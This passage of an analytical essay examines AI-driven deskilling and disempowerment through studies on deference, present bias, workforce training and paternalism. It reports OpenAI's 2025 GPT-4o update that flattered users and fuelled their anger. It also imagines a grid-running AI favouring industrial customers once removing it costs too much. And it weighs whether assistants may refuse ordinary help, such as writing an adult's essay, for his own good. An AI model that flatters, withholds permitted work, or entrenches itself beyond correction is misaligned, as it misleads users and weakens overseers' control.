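Vallor did not claim that this must happen. She thought technology could also improve moral skill, but doubted that markets were pushing it that way. A chatbot could give the woman practice she might not otherwise get by asking how her brother might describe the quarrel, but simply taking her side would give her no practice and might do harm. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that people who discussed a conflict with a flattering AI became less willing to repair the relationship. But that was an immediate effect. Showing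 that people lose moral skill would take years, and researchers would first have to agree on how to measure it.

### When it is reasonable to defer

People defer to better judges all the time, and would be foolish not to. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and that deferring to a statistically superior system may even be the best thing to do. Sharma and colleagues don't regard deference as a harm in itself either.

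Sharma and colleagues invented conversations to test AI models. In one, a tired man with a report due at five has not eaten by one o'clock and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". Both possible replies tell him to stop and eat, but the second adds that he knows his own body best and asks what seems doable. They class the first reply as supporting disempowerment and the second as avoiding it. But eating lunch would hardly go against his values, and people often ask a friend to decide for them when they are too tired to think.

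The first experiment gives a rough idea of how accurate an AI must be on factual questions before people do better by accepting all its answers. People who consulted the chatbot rejected 7.3 per cent of its right answers and 20.2 per cent of its wrong ones. If an AI gets a share a of questions right, people using their own judgement would lose 0.073a by rejecting right answers and gain at most 0.202(1 − a) by rejecting wrong ones. The two are equal when a is about 0.73.

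Participants therefore did better by judging for themselves than they would have by always following a chatbot that was right half the time. If it had been right 95 per cent of the time and they had rejected its answers at the same rates, they would have lost about 7 percentage points and gained at most 1, so they would have done better to accept every answer. Careful checking would be better than either approach, but it takes time and is worthwhile only when a mistake would be costly or the check is quick, such as adding up the price of a bat and a ball.

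The calculation depends on people knowing how reliable the AI is on the kind of question they are asking. They can't judge this from a confident tone, so they need a track record or independent tests. They also need some assurance about the AI's aims. Sharma and colleagues observe that doctors have great power over patients, and that the profession responds by training doctors in ethics and making the patient's interests central. A chatbot whose makers train it partly to please deserves that kind of trust less.

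Questions about how to live are harder to hand over. The chatbot was given only one side of the quarrel, and its advice cannot account for how much the woman would miss her brother unless she works that out and includes it. Even a correct verdict would not show her how to judge the next quarrel. There is also little sign that present chatbots are better judges of people's lives. In a randomised trial in 2025, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily followed an AI's personal advice but it did not improve their well-being.

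The machines Russell imagines would judge facts better than people do, and perhaps also what would make each person happy. People could then reasonably defer to them on almost any single question, and someone who did so every time would never make a mistake they could recognise. If Vallor is right that judgement needs practice, that person would also gradually lose the judgement needed to decide whether the machines still deserve trust.

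## Why people would override an AI that holds back

Suppose the sales manager who has an AI write her Friday report in Spanish notices that her own Spanish is getting worse. On Monday she sets the assistant to only mark her mistakes. On Friday afternoon, with the page still blank, she tells it to write the report. Russell's prediction assumes that people will repeatedly override such limits, and that companies will build assistants that make this easy.

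### Monday's plan and Friday's choice

Economists often describe present bias with the quasi-hyperbolic model. If u₀ is what a person gains or loses now, and u₁, u₂ and so on are what she gains or loses in later periods, she values the whole as

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

δ represents ordinary impatience, which makes an outcome count for a little less with each further period of delay. β is an extra discount factor on everything that isn't happening now, and it is below 1 for someone with present bias. It applies to Friday's outcomes when she considers them on Monday but no longer applies on Friday, so she can rank the same two options differently on the two days.

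Suppose the manager's δ is 1 and her β is 0.5. Writing the report herself takes 6 units of effort on the day and gives her practice worth 10 units later. Having the assistant write it is worth 0. On Monday both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so writing it herself is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = +2, and she sets the assistant to hold back. On Friday the effort is immediate and she discounts only the benefit, so writing it herself is worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1. She overrides the assistant, although she has learned nothing new since Monday.

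People do reverse themselves like this. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) describes an experiment in which people chose from 24 films, some light and some serious. A light film was the choice of 66 per cent of people for the same evening, 37 per cent for the following week and 29 per cent for two weeks ahead.

But a β of 0.5 is probably too low. The manager plans to write the report if the benefit exceeds the effort, but she actually writes it only if β times the benefit exceeds the effort. With a benefit of 10 and a β of 0.5, she breaks her plan whenever the effort is between 5 and 10. Laibson cites experiments with real work in which the estimates of β were much closer to 1, including 0.93 in Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) and 0.82 in Fedyk (2017). At either value the manager would write her report, because even 0.82 × 10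 is well above the effort of 6. She would break her plan only on tasks whose benefit barely exceeded the effort.

Russell therefore needs a reason why small lapses would grow, and fading skill could be one. Suppose β is 0.82 and the report normally takes her 8 units of effort, so she just manages to write it. One Friday she is tired and it would take 9, so the assistant writes it. If a few such weeks leave her rusty enough that an ordinary report takes 8.5, she will plan each Monday to write it but give up when Friday comes. Once it takes 11, the report isn't worth the effort even when she considers it on Monday, and she stops planning to write it. Her choices are then consistent, and a survey taken at that stage would record a considered preference for ease.

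This is one way Russell's slope could be slippery, though the numbers are invented. For a skill that fades slowly, the downside might hardly grow.

It also matters whether the manager expects to lapse. Economists call people sophisticated if they know they will be present-biased in future, and naive if they expect to keep to their plans. Fedyk's participants estimated other people's β at 0.87, close to the truth, but their own at 1.03, which means they thought they had no present bias. A naive manager would have no reason on Monday to make the setting hard to change.

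### When help costs a cent more

An assistant can hold back without refusing, by making help a little slower or more expensive. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested the effect of price with logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order using five clues. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for twenty minutes with help available to some of them, then alone again.

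Wu and colleagues randomly assigned people to solve puzzles with no help, or to pay either 0.1 points (about 1.5 cents) or 0.18 points (about 2.7 cents) for each request for help. Each request revealed the right place for one object. Each solved puzzle earned a point, worth 15 cents in that phase. The analysis covered 124 people.

| Group | People | Average requests | Gain in correct objects per minute, first phase to last | Seconds per puzzle in the last phase |
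|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 42 | none possible | 1.95 | 92 |
| Help at 0.18 points | 39 | 3.33 | 1.66 | 87 |
| Help at 0.1 points | 43 | 6.67 | 1.32 | 112 |

Because people were randomly assigned to groups, these comparisons can show the effect of the price. People with cheap help asked twice as often, but neither that difference nor the smaller gain compared with the group that had no help is statistically significant. The slower times afterwards are firmer evidence. All three groups were about equally accurate in the last phase, so the cheap-help group could still solve the puzzles but took longer.

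Wu and colleagues also report that people who asked for help did worse after it was removed, placing 3.42 objects correctly per minute against 3.86 for those who never asked. This is only a correlation, since 42 of the 75 people who never asked had no help available, and the other 33 may have found the puzzles easy. People who spent more of their time working before they asked tended to improve more, while the number of requests made no difference. The link between working first and improving was also weak, and it could have been chance once the researchers accounted for which group people were in.

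If charging a cent can halve the number of requests for help, a small obstacle may be enough to keep people practising, and a company that removed it for convenience would undo much of that benefit. But the experiment doesn't test whether people break their own plans, because nobody had planned to do without help. Someone who paid 1.5 cents for a clue to a 15-cent puzzle may just have made a good bargain.

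### Which assistant sells

Companies learn what users like largely from users' behavior and ratings at the moment of use. The manager would give a thumbs up on Friday, when the finished report appears, and nobody would ask what she had wanted on Monday. A company that trained its model on such ratings would teach it to satisfy the preference that overrode her plan. Sharma and colleagues found higher approval for potentially disempowering conversations, which is consistent with this.

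A company that resisted this could lose customers. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction, recommends assistants that make users think. It acknowledges that users may respond by seeking help elsewhere, which it counts as a possible way to reduce dependence. They might turn to a colleague or a book, but another chatbot is easier to reach. If the manager could not change her assistant's setting until Saturday, she could still paste her notes into a competitor's assistant on Friday. Gottlieb and Zhang (2020), in *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, analyse present-biased consumers mathematically and find that firms supply no commitment device unless they can make their contracts exclusive.

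Some institutions restrain people and still attract them. Laibson's examples include teachers who ban laptops and employers who set intermediate deadlines. He points out that students mostly don't ask for such rules and colleges mostly don't advertise them. He argues that people choose a college or an employer partly by how satisfied earlier students or workers were, so a strict institution can attract even people who think they need no discipline.

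An assistant that held back could in principle succeed in the same way, if people chose assistants by how earlier users felt a few years later. But Laibson says this mechanism breaks down when the costs or benefits come late, as he says they do in learning, savings and health. The manager's Spanish would decline over months, while her review of the assistant would probably be about how good the reports were. An assistant that holds back is more likely to succeed where someone other than the user chooses it, such as a school buying a tutor for its pupils, because the school chooses in advance and does not have to do the homework.

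### The flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and later withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how users' approval helped make the model worse by the company's own standards.

At one stage of training, OpenAI gives a model prompts, scores its responses, and adjusts it to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether a response is correct, safe, liked by users, and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or excessive eagerness to please.

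The updated model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which specifically measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried it and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well. It finished the release on Friday 25 April. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

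OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that he found it concerning that the company had deployed a model with goals so different from the ones it wanted. OpenAI seems to have made the model sycophantic unintentionally. It gave more weight to what users approved of in the moment, and the rule against sycophancy then had much less effect. A rule that a model should sometimes leave work to the user could weaken in the same way.

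The case supports Russell only up to a point. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and because it had made several changes at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Flattering people is also different from doing their work for them. And VentureBeat (2025) described widespread complaints that the model had become excessively flattering, which OpenAI began to withdraw within three days of completing the release. But the flattery was easy to notice. If an update made the assistant do slightly more of the manager's work, she would see a better report and have no reason to complain.

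OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That is an improvement if people come to regret the help they took, but someone who doesn't notice their skill fading may stay satisfied for years. OpenAI also promised users more control over how ChatGPT behaves. With more control, the manager could ask the AI to hold back, then cancel that request just as easily a few days later.

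### People who tie their own hands

If present bias alone explained why people override an AI that holds back, people who knew about their bias would want protection from it, and some do. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports an experiment in which a bank in the Philippines offered 710 customers a savings account that they could not draw on, except in emergencies, until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so its only attraction was the restriction. It was opened by 202 customers, or 28.4 per cent. After a year, average savings among everyone offered the account had risen by 81 percentage points more than in the comparison group.

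*Price and Control Elasticities of Demand for Savings* (Karlan and Zinman, 2014), another Philippine study, found that 23 per cent accepted a similar account. Laibson mentions a laboratory experiment closer to the manager's situation, in which 36.4 per cent of people were willing to use a device that stopped them from surfing the web while they worked. In Augenblick and his colleagues' experiment, 48 of 80 participants agreed to bind themselves to their earlier plan for the work, but they were generally unwilling to pay for it.

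Signing up for a savings commitment is easier than keeping it. John (2015), in *When Commitment Fails*, points out that half of the 202 customers in the first study never made another deposit after opening the account. In her own experiment, also in the Philippines, 27 per cent of those offered an account that required regular deposits took it, and they chose their own penalty for missing a deposit. Average savings rose, but 80 per cent of the customers picked the smallest penalty allowed, and 55 per cent defaulted and had to pay it.

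John thinks that many customers knew they had a problem but underestimated it, and in the model that mistake could leave someone worse off. The manager with a β of 0.5 falls short by 1 on Friday, so any immediate fine over 1 would get her to write the report. If she believes her β is 0.55, she expects to fall short by only 0.5 and thinks a fine of 0.6 is enough. On Friday it isn't, so the assistant writes the report and she also pays the fine.

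The take-up figures may also overstate how many people want to restrain themselves. In a gym attendance experiment with 1,248 people, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022, *Who Chooses Commitment?*) found that about half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often. They also found little connection between accepting a contract and being present-biased, and people became less keen on the contracts after receiving information about their own inconsistency. Some people who accept such offers are presumably confused, or just agreeable.

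Some people already set limits on their own use of AI. In interviews for *The New Calculator?* (2025), university students described personal rules such as editing the AI's text but not copying it, or letting it assist but not do the work for them. Fewer were thinking about keeping their skills. Only their own resolve held them to these rules, so the interviews are evidence of the limits they endorse, but not of how they behave when a deadline is close.

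Even so, the evidence suggests that some people would try to resist overriding the AI. Perhaps a quarter or a third of people will accept a restriction on themselves if it is free, and some of them benefit. Far fewer will pay for one, so companies have little reason to sell them. Ashraf and her colleagues note that a bank may not find a commitment account profitable if it thinks too few customers recognise their lack of self-control.

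### Good reasons to override

Some overrides are corrections rather than lapses, because the setting no longer serves the manager's own plan. On Monday she could not have known that a customer would call her in on Friday morning and leave her half an hour for the report. If writing it in that time would cost her 12, she would have agreed on Monday that the assistant should do it. She might also learn that she is moving to a job where she will not need Spanish, or find that the assistant holds back on routine messages that never gave her any practice.

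*Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?* (Laibson, 2015) presents a model of procrastination in which the costs of commitment often outweigh its perceived benefits, partly because the value of a person's time changes from day to day. On this account, even people who know they are present-biased can be right to keep their options open.

The manager's plan on Monday may not deserve priority over her choice on Friday. She might have made the plan out of guilt, or because her employer approves of self-improvement, and Friday's choice might better reflect what she wants. The model describes only how her preferences differ between the two days, so economists who call Friday's choice a mistake are assuming that Monday's preferences should take priority.

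People's own descriptions don't settle the matter either. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), researchers asked young adults about dependence on AI. One participant they classed as dependent described no longer doing their own research and "deciding to save time" with chatbots that made life easier. Even the participant may not know whether this was a sensible choice or an excuse.

### Telling weakness from preference

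How often someone uses AI is poor evidence of weak will, because a heavy user may be getting just what she wants. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) draws on addiction research, which treats impaired control and failed attempts to cut down as signs of a problem. If a manager has tried three times to write her own reports and gone back to the assistant each time, that is better evidence of weak will than the number of reports the assistant has written.

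Researchers could test for present bias more directly by having some people choose how much their assistant should help with a task today, and others choose for a similar task next week. If people chose more restraint for next week, as with the serious films, present bias would be a likely reason. The researchers would also need to ask the same people both questions and count reversals in each direction, because counting only one direction could overstate the evidence for present bias. In the survey by Ashraf and colleagues, 27.5 per cent of customers were more patient about the future than about the present, but 19.8 per cent were the other way round, which the team put down mostly to noise.

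Researchers could next offer people a free lock that keeps the assistant holding back and takes a day to open. People who know they have present bias should want one. Researchers could offer others the opposite lock, which would make them let the assistant do the work, to see how many people accept whatever lock they are offered. They could also record when people override the assistant. If overrides cluster on days with unexpected deadlines, many are probably reasonable, whereas overrides on ordinary afternoons look more like lapses.

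None of the studies above followed people who had set an assistant to hold back. The most informative test would be to follow such people for a year, then measure what each can still do unaided, tell them the result, and ask them to choose a setting for the next month. A person who saw how much she had lost and still chose full help, for next month as well as for today, would have a considered preference for ease, unless losing the skill had changed what she wanted. Her answers from the start of the year would help show whether it had. If most people had wanted full help from the beginning, Russell would be wrong about what they prefer. If most kept choosing restraint for the next month and then cancelling it on the day, he would be right about both what they prefer and their weakness in acting on it.

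## How a whole society could lose the ability to run itself

Someone who has let a skill fade can usually relearn it from people who still have it. That stops being true if nearly everyone lets it fade. Russell argues that this could happen to most of the skills that keep a civilisation going, as his cruise-ship future requires.

### A trillion years of teaching

In *Human Compatible*, Russell estimates that about a hundred billion people have lived, and that they have spent on the order of a trillion person-years teaching and learning, or roughly ten years each. Each generation had to teach the next or its knowledge would be lost, because books could store knowledge but only people could understand and use it. Machines that could also understand and use it, for example to run a sewage works, would for the first time remove the need to teach it to people.

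In his CNN interview, Russell described an early form of the problem in schools and asked how anyone could motivate students to write essays that ChatGPT could produce in two seconds.

People do learn things without needing to. In Britain, volunteers still drive and repair steam locomotives decades after the railways stopped using them, even though the work is hard and dirty. They do it because they love steam locomotives, and it is harder to imagine people volunteering to treat sewage. If people learned only what they enjoyed, they would keep many skills, but probably not the ones a civilisation most needs.

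### Fewer learners, then fewer teachers

Suppose a law firm hires ten graduates a year to read contracts and flag problems. Their reading isn't worth much to clients, but it is how they learn to be lawyers. Then an AI starts reading the contracts for almost nothing, and the firm hires only two graduates a year. It still has all its senior lawyers, so its advice is as good as before. It could keep training ten, but it would have to pay for the training, and rival firms could then hire them away. So every firm has a reason to leave the training to others.

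The effects would appear slowly. In a hypothetical profession of 1,000 people with 40-year careers, 25 retire and 25 join each year. If the number joining fell to 5 a year, the profession would still have 980 members after one year, 600 after twenty and 200 after forty. After twenty years, 500 of the 600 would be in the second half of their careers.

The time needed to rebuild the profession depends on how many members are left to teach. If each member can train one newcomer in four years, and nobody retires, 600 people can restore the profession to 1,000 within four years. It would take 200 people up to twelve years and 10 people up to twenty-eight. Each time the number of teachers halves, rebuilding takes another four years. Once there are none, people have to work the skill out again from books and machines.

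People who can check the machines become scarce too. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to people who oversee AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. They also warn that poor oversight could make later models worse, because developers commonly train models on human feedback. Their position paper relies on other people's studies.

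When a skill becomes scarce, employers usually pay more for it, so more people learn it and the shortage ends. But if machines do the work, employers don't need to pay more for people who can do it. Wages would rise only where customers, insurers or the law still required a human. The number of people who keep a skill may therefore depend on how many such jobs remain.

### Young workers

If the loop had begun, employers would be keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen have reported roughly this pattern in the United States. According to *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, mostly because employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them. The team's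 2025 estimate, cited in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), was 16 per cent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a British study in which firms highly exposed to AI also slowed their hiring, particularly for junior posts.

Remote work could explain some of this. Many jobs exposed to AI are office jobs that people can do from home, where beginners can't learn by watching colleagues. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research by Emanuel and colleagues showing that remote work makes junior staff costlier to train. It also cites Lambert and Schindler, who note that the rise of remote work slightly predates generative AI. According to *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), the apparent effect of AI weakens considerably in some settings once researchers account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues reply that the gap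 they found remains after they allow for how easily people can do each job remotely. It also remains when they leave out technology firms and allow for exposure to interest rates.

The timing also weakens the case that AI is to blame. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* finds that the risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. It also cites researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who found that advertisements for junior and senior posts in these occupations fell at similar rates. A general slowdown in hiring could hurt young people most even if no employer singled them out, because people who already have jobs don't need to be hired. These findings don't rule out AI as a cause of the later decline, but they make it hard to say how much of the gap is due to AI.

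Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would show only that fewer young people were getting jobs in certain occupations, and some of them may be learning another trade. The gap is also recent, and in the invented profession above, cutting the intake by a fifth for four years would leave it only 20 people short out of 1,000. But whether AI or remote work caused the gap matters less for the loop. If remote work caused it, the gap shows that employers train fewer people when training costs more, and the loop depends on employers doing this.

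### When institutions no longer need people

People could lose their influence over society even if they kept all their skills. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they cannot function without human work, thought and consent. Workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere and citizens can vote a government out. As AI replaces what people contribute, these checks could weaken even if nobody seizes power.

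A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and employed. It also needs clerks and soldiers, who can refuse an order. If it drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies and machines did the clerks' work, it could neglect the schools without running short of money or staff. Political scientists have made a similar argument about states that depend on oil revenue.

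Competition could drive the change. Kulveit and colleagues recognise their scenario in a 2023 classification of risks by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. Critch and Russell described institutions gradually handing control to AI because it works faster and because fully automated companies can close deals with one another more quickly.

Losing power is different from enfeeblement, which is losing the ability to do things for oneself. A country's engineers might all know how to run its power stations, but they would gain nothing by striking if machines could keep the stations running. Conversely, the passengers on Russell's cruise ship can hardly do anything for themselves, yet the machines still do what they want. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists enfeeblement and the concentration of power as separate risks. Training people would help with enfeeblement, but it would not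 oblige anyone to listen to them.

Losing skills and losing bargaining power could make each other worse. People who can't run anything have less to bargain with, and if nobody wants their work, they have less reason to study.

One objection to Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that institutions already serve many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners and children. But pensioners vote, and children have parents who work and vote, so these groups don't show how institutions would treat people if they needed hardly anyone. The argument also doesn't assume that institutions serve people only because they need them. Law, habit and affection may protect people too, and the main uncertainty in the argument is how much they would do so if institutions no longer needed people.

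*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. AI depends on chip factories, power stations and investors, and a society in serious trouble might stop supplying them. Progress could then stall before people had lost much influence. But the stall would help them little if they already depended on AI systems they could no longer afford to improve.

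### How experts rank the risk

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to compare 24 risks over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

One of the risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covered people delegating key decisions to AI and AI making decisions that reduce human control. Under this definition, people might come to feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life or become "cognitively enfeebled". Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, and 127 claimed expertise in this one.

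Loss of agency was not among the five risks that the experts rated most severe, which were dangerous capabilities in AI systems, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information. It also missed the top five when the researchers asked everyone to name the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, followed by the concentration of power at 23.5 per cent. These results suggest that experts worry more about who will control AI than about people losing the ability to act for themselves.

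But the study was poorly suited to judging Russell's worry. Five years is short for a process that could take a generation. The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss and damage to democracy, but not the loss of human abilities, so a population that could no longer do anything for itself would have scored very low if it stayed safe, solvent and free. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture a severe security disaster than a severe but gradual social change.

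The panel still gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical steps against it. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or the global collapse of democracy. That chance seems high for a loss of agency within five years. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often rate extreme outcomes as more likely than practised forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

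One expert chose loss of agency as a top concern because it would be "highly neglected over the next 5 years", though people might still be able to avoid the worst during that time. The expert expected society to depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that nobody could simply turn them off.

### Everyone is a passenger already

The strongest objection to Russell's picture is that almost everyone already depends on specialists for things like clean water and medicine, and lives longer and more comfortably than their self-reliant ancestors did. If people already leave this work to others, it may not matter much to them whether humans or AI systems do it.

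The usual reply is that some people still have the skills and can teach them, explain what they are doing and take over when equipment fails. They also live in the society they serve, so an engineer who lets the water supply become unsafe is also at risk from it.

That reply needs a qualification, because people already rely on machines for things no human can do. Nobody could calculate tomorrow's weather forecast by hand in time for it to be useful. But some people understand how the forecasting programs work, and could repair them or write new ones. Forster's engineers had lost this understanding, and it may be harder to keep with AI. Russell told CNN in 2023 that even the companies that make large language models do not understand how the models work internally.

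The objection therefore succeeds against any demand that everyone should be able to run things. A society can be safe even if most people can't run it, as long as enough people understand the machinery and train their successors. Russell wants much more than this, because he cares about how people live as well as whether they are safe. If very few people could run things, the problem of power would also return, because everyone else would depend on them.

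### Taking back a power grid

Grey and Segerie distinguish between disasters that humanity could recover from and permanent ones. A society can likewise ask, of any service it hands to machines, who could take it back, how fast and at what cost.

A power grid is a good example because supply has to match demand from second to second. Much of the work is already automatic. Protective devices cut off a faulty line in a fraction of a second, faster than any person could. Human operators decide which power stations should run, how much capacity to hold in reserve and which lines to switch off for repair. After a total blackout, they have to restart the grid piece by piece, which they rarely get to practise on the grid itself.

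Suppose an AI takes over the operators' decisions and makes them well. The entries below are invented and describe no actual grid.

| Time since the handover | Who could take the grid back | How fast | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | The former operators, who are still on the staff | Within hours | $50 million, mostly for extra reserve capacity |
| 10 years | A few former operators who are out of practice | Within a year | $1 billion, for training, extra capacity and some power cuts |
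| 30 years | Nobody who has ever done it | Ten years or more | $30 billion, to rebuild much of the grid |

Forgetting explains only part of the rise. Over thirty years, engineers would add millions of batteries, cars and solar panels, and arrange them in ways that only the AI could coordinate. Even operators who had lost none of their skill could not run that grid by hand. To regain control, people would first have to build a simpler grid, and ration electricity while they built it. A society that wants to be able to run a service without AI therefore has to limit how far engineers redesign the service around it, as well as keep people in practice.

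The cost of taking a service back from an AI also determines how badly the AI can treat people before they act. Suppose the AI starts favouring large industrial customers, and this costs households $200 million a year, or $4 billion over twenty years. Taking the grid back would cost less than that after one or ten years of AI control, but more after thirty, when households would do better to put up with the unfairness. They would still have the legal right to switch the AI off, but their threat to do so would no longer be very credible.

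The test needs evidence of current ability, because a utility could list trained operators who had not made a real decision for years. A trial in which people ran part of the grid for a few hours would be better evidence than their certificates, but it would not show whether they could run it for months or restart it after a blackout.

Testing one service at a time could also lead a society to overestimate its ability to take services back from AI. Operators taking back the grid would need working telephones, and engineers taking back the telephone network would need electricity. Both groups might also be relying on the same few hundred retired engineers. A society could pass the test for each service and still be unable to take back several at once, which it might have to do if one company's AI ran them all.

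## Whether an AI may refuse help for a person's own good

A forty-year-old man who left school at sixteen takes an evening course in history because he wants to learn to argue in writing. The course has no grades or certificate, so using an AI would cheat nobody. The night before an essay is due, he asks his AI assistant to write it for him. Agreeing would deprive him of the practice he enrolled for, and he may never learn if this happens every week, but refusing would overrule an adult's decision about how to spend his own evening.

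Russell told 80,000 Hours that a well-designed machine would sometimes leave people to tie their own shoelaces. Robert Wiblin replied that there was something "interestingly patronizing" about the image. Russell accepted that comparing the machines to parents was wrong, because "we are not the children of the machines". If anything, he said, people are the parents, yet the machines would be treating them as children. He knew of no better model in nature or human society, so people would have to work out the relationship from scratch.

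That concedes Wiblin's point but leaves open whether the machine may refuse. Later in the interview, Russell distinguished what people do from what they prefer. People are damaging the climate, although they would not prefer a mostly uninhabitable Earth. He thought AI could help them notice this and change what they do. But helping the learner notice that he is giving up his practice is much milder than refusing to write the essay for him.

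### When withholding help is interference

Paternalism means interfering with someone for his own good, and it isn't obvious that refusing to write a learner's essay interferes with him. A friend who won't write it leaves the learner as free as before. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, set aside cases such as a government giving people goods instead of cash because it doubts they would spend the cash on what they need.

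Mill made a similar distinction near the end of *On Liberty*, where he turned from the question of restraining people to that of helping them. He thought people should often do things themselves, such as decide cases as jurors, even if officials would do them better, because the practice strengthens their "active faculties" and exercises their judgement. He called these questions of development rather than of liberty. On this view, an assistant could leave the learner to write his own essay for the same reason that a state leaves verdicts to juries, and this would not restrain him.

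But an assistant differs from the friend in two ways. The friend can refuse simply because she wants her Sunday evening to herself, whereas an assistant that could write the essay in seconds would be refusing only for the learner's sake. The learner can also ask elsewhere after the friend refuses. If he can open another chatbot, his assistant's refusal delays him by a minute, but if every chatbot refuses, he can't get the help, much like a patient whose doctor refuses to prescribe a prescription-only drug. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the best analysis of paternalism may differ between medicine and government, and AI assistants may need their own. At least when a person has nowhere else to go, a refusal restricts him enough to need a justification.

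### What Mill, Dworkin and Feinberg allow

Mill would let the assistant advise and persuade the learner, but not compel him for his own good. If someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, Mill would allow anyone to seize him, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, a sane adult should get a warning and then decide for himself.

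Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill. The first is that people know their own circumstances best and care most about their own interests, so others who interfere usually get it wrong. This argument weakens as machines get better at predicting what people will regret. The second is that making one's own choices is part of being an independent person, whether or not the choices are wise. This argument holds however capable the machine is, but it gives little guidance about people whose choices now will leave them less able to choose later.

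Dworkin quotes a passage from *Principles of Political Economy* in which Mill recognizes part of the problem. Mill writes that "the uncultivated cannot be competent judges of cultivation" and that those who most need to become wiser usually want it least. But he was discussing exceptions to leaving people to the market, including what governments might provide. The passage supports offering the learner a tutor he didn't ask for more clearly than it supports refusing him the essay.

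The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg accepted only soft paternalism, which protects people from choices that are not voluntary enough, such as those made by mistake, in panic or while drunk. Hard paternalism would protect competent adults even from fully voluntary choices. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg imagines a doctor who refuses to give a patient a harmful drug. If the patient wrongly denies that the drug is harmful, the state may back the doctor, because the patient isn't choosing what he thinks he is. If he says he wants the harm, the request is so strange that someone should find out whether he is ill. If he says the pleasure is worth the risk, the state should normally let him decide, though Feinberg found this case the most troublesome.

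If a learner asks for a finished essay because he believes reading one will teach him as much as writing one, the assistant can correct him. If he knows what he is giving up and would rather spend the time with his mother, the choice is his. If he is panicking at midnight, a short interruption might show whether he means it. Feinberg allowed such interruptions to establish whether a choice is really the person's own, not whether it is wise. But he had in mind conduct that hardly any normal person would choose. Plenty of calm people ask for finished essays, so the request alone may not justify an interruption on his grounds.

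Soft paternalism also applies to one choice at a time, whereas a skill fades over hundreds of them. Each request may be voluntary enough, since one essay matters little, but the learner may still lose a skill he never chose to lose. A stricter standard of voluntariness wouldn't solve this, because most people are a little tired, hurried or misinformed, and an assistant that looked for a flaw in a request would nearly always find one.

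Richard Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, thinks Feinberg gives voluntary choice too much weight. A person can make a long series of fully voluntary choices that all end in disaster, and some people are, through no fault of their own, much worse at choosing than others. Arneson thinks interference can be right if it is slight and the harm it prevents is great enough. That would let an assistant refuse the learner if he stood to lose a great deal. But a company's machine would then be weighing the loss against the interference for millions of people. Arneson also counts autonomy as a key part of a good life, so frequent refusals would damage some of the good they were meant to protect.

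Dworkin asked what limits fully rational people would accept as insurance against their own ignorance and weakness. He thought they would accept some limits on dangerous and irreversible decisions, most readily those that preserve a person's ability to consider and carry out his own decisions. This is close to Russell's reason for holding back. Dworkin also put a heavy burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere, and insisted on the least restrictive means even at great expense, so an assistant would have to try advice before refusing help. But the agreement is hypothetical, and Dworkin admitted that a dispute about what rational people would accept may really be a disagreement about values. A company that prizes good writing could easily conclude that rational people prize it too.

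### Selling oneself into slavery

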